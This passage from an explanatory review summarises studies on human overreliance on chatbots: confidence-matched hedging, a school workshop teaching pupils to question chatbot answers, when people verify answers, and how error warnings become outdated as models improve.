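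The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people's estimates did. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing, was about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models and about 0.59 to 0.60 for people. People also tended to be overconfident on the multiple-choice questions. So the models' probabilities contained useful information about their errors that was missing from the default explanations.

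In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether the explanations said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People were more confident when the wording was more certain. Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, to simulate a chatbot that hedges at the right times. In those cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study did not report how often people accepted right answers or wrong ones, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from trusting the right answers and how much from doubting the wrong ones. People might also learn to take the wording more seriously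 if they used a chatbot whose wording reliably matched its confidence, which nobody in the experiment did.

Better judgement of the chatbot did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, people chose the chatbot's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Doubting an answer doesn't help a person who has to answer anyway and doesn't know a better one. Outside an experiment, they could look it up, ask someone or put off the decision.

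The method also depends on the reliability of models' confidence, which varies with how researchers measure it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) showed that large models' probabilities could match their accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, depending on the question's format. Most chatbot answers are long and mix right and wrong claims. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, write that it remains difficult to compute language models' uncertainty reliably. The models that Steyvers's team used are also old, so their scores may not describe current ones.

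Poor confidence scores would remove the benefit. If the software in the example flagged 20% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones, the user would lose 2.4 right answers to avoid 0.5 wrong ones. The user might also trust the four unflagged wrong answers more than before.

### Training pupils to question a chatbot

Schools could teach people to find cues for themselves instead of changing the chatbot. The short text about ChatGPT seemed to make Estonian pupils reject more right answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried longer, more practical teaching with 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school.

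Of the 116 pupils, 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. They learned how chatbots work and fail, and practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the result and improving the prompt. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had left important information out of half of the prompts without telling the pupils, and these prompts tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

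| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group accepted fewer poor prompts and not measurably fewer good ones, but the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence of better discernment. The evidence is stronger for pupils' judgments of the chatbot's answers, where the workshop group distinguished more sharply between answers to good and poor prompts.

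Rejecting a good prompt also did the workshop group less harm. The control group scored about 4.3 points lower on problems where they replaced a good prompt than on those where they kept it. The workshop group showed no such loss, presumably because their replacements were better, which suggests that general scepticism does less harm when people can replace what they reject with something good.

This doesn't show that the workshop caused the differences. The school's timetable, not chance, determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who had attended missed the test. Clerc and colleagues also measured acceptance of prompts, which isn't the same as acceptance of right and wrong answers. Two days is also too soon to know whether the habits last.

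### Who checks, and what it costs

Many of these cues depend on people checking the answers they doubt. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied what people do when checking is easy. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could click a button to open a Google search, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

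Of the 199 participants, 82 consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 consulted none. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to how much they checked. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, and people checked more when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot.

Participants' sense of what was too hard was not a good guide, because it went with rejecting more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Familiarity with AI terms was more useful. Participants who had it did better when the chatbot was wrong and showed no measurable difference when it was right, although they didn't check answers more often. These are correlations, and people willing to install a tracking extension may not be typical.

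If this pattern is common, a reminder to check important information would do little for people who already check everything, and perhaps for those who never check. Only 54 people in the experiment checked some answers but not others. Flagging particular answers could help those 54 choose which to check, and might persuade some of the others that checking one answer in ten is worthwhile.

Checking also doesn't guarantee a better answer. The number of ordinary websites people visited did not predict whether they got a question right, but people who consulted more AI tools did better. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so a quick search could easily have led people to a page with the same mistake.

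Checking also takes time. In Kim's experiment on sources, people who opened a link spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes for those who had links but didn't open them. An extra minute is little to spend on checking a drug dose, but a lot to spend on every fact in a casual conversation. A check is worthwhile when the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the harm the check would prevent, outweighs the time it takes. For the chatbot in the example, a random answer has a 5% chance of being wrong and a flagged one about 46%, so the same check is worth about nine times as much on a flagged answer.

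### Warnings that stay the same while systems improve

A cue that works well now can become harmful after the system improves. Suppose the chatbot in the example improves until only one answer in 100 is wrong, while the software still flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Per 100 answers, the user now rejects 2.5 right ones to avoid 0.4 wrong ones. The flags are then worth having only if accepting a wrong answer does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, compared with 1.2 times before.

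Chatbots can improve quickly enough to make a warning about their errors outdated. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions from a public collection that earlier models had answered badly, but current models got most of them right, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves. A notice based on the old failures would have steered users away from answers that were now correct.

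Descriptions of where a system fails are especially likely to go out of date, because they make specific claims about one version. Cabrera and colleagues recommend retesting a model whenever it changes and giving users a new description. That would also help when an update makes a system worse at something users have learned to trust it with.
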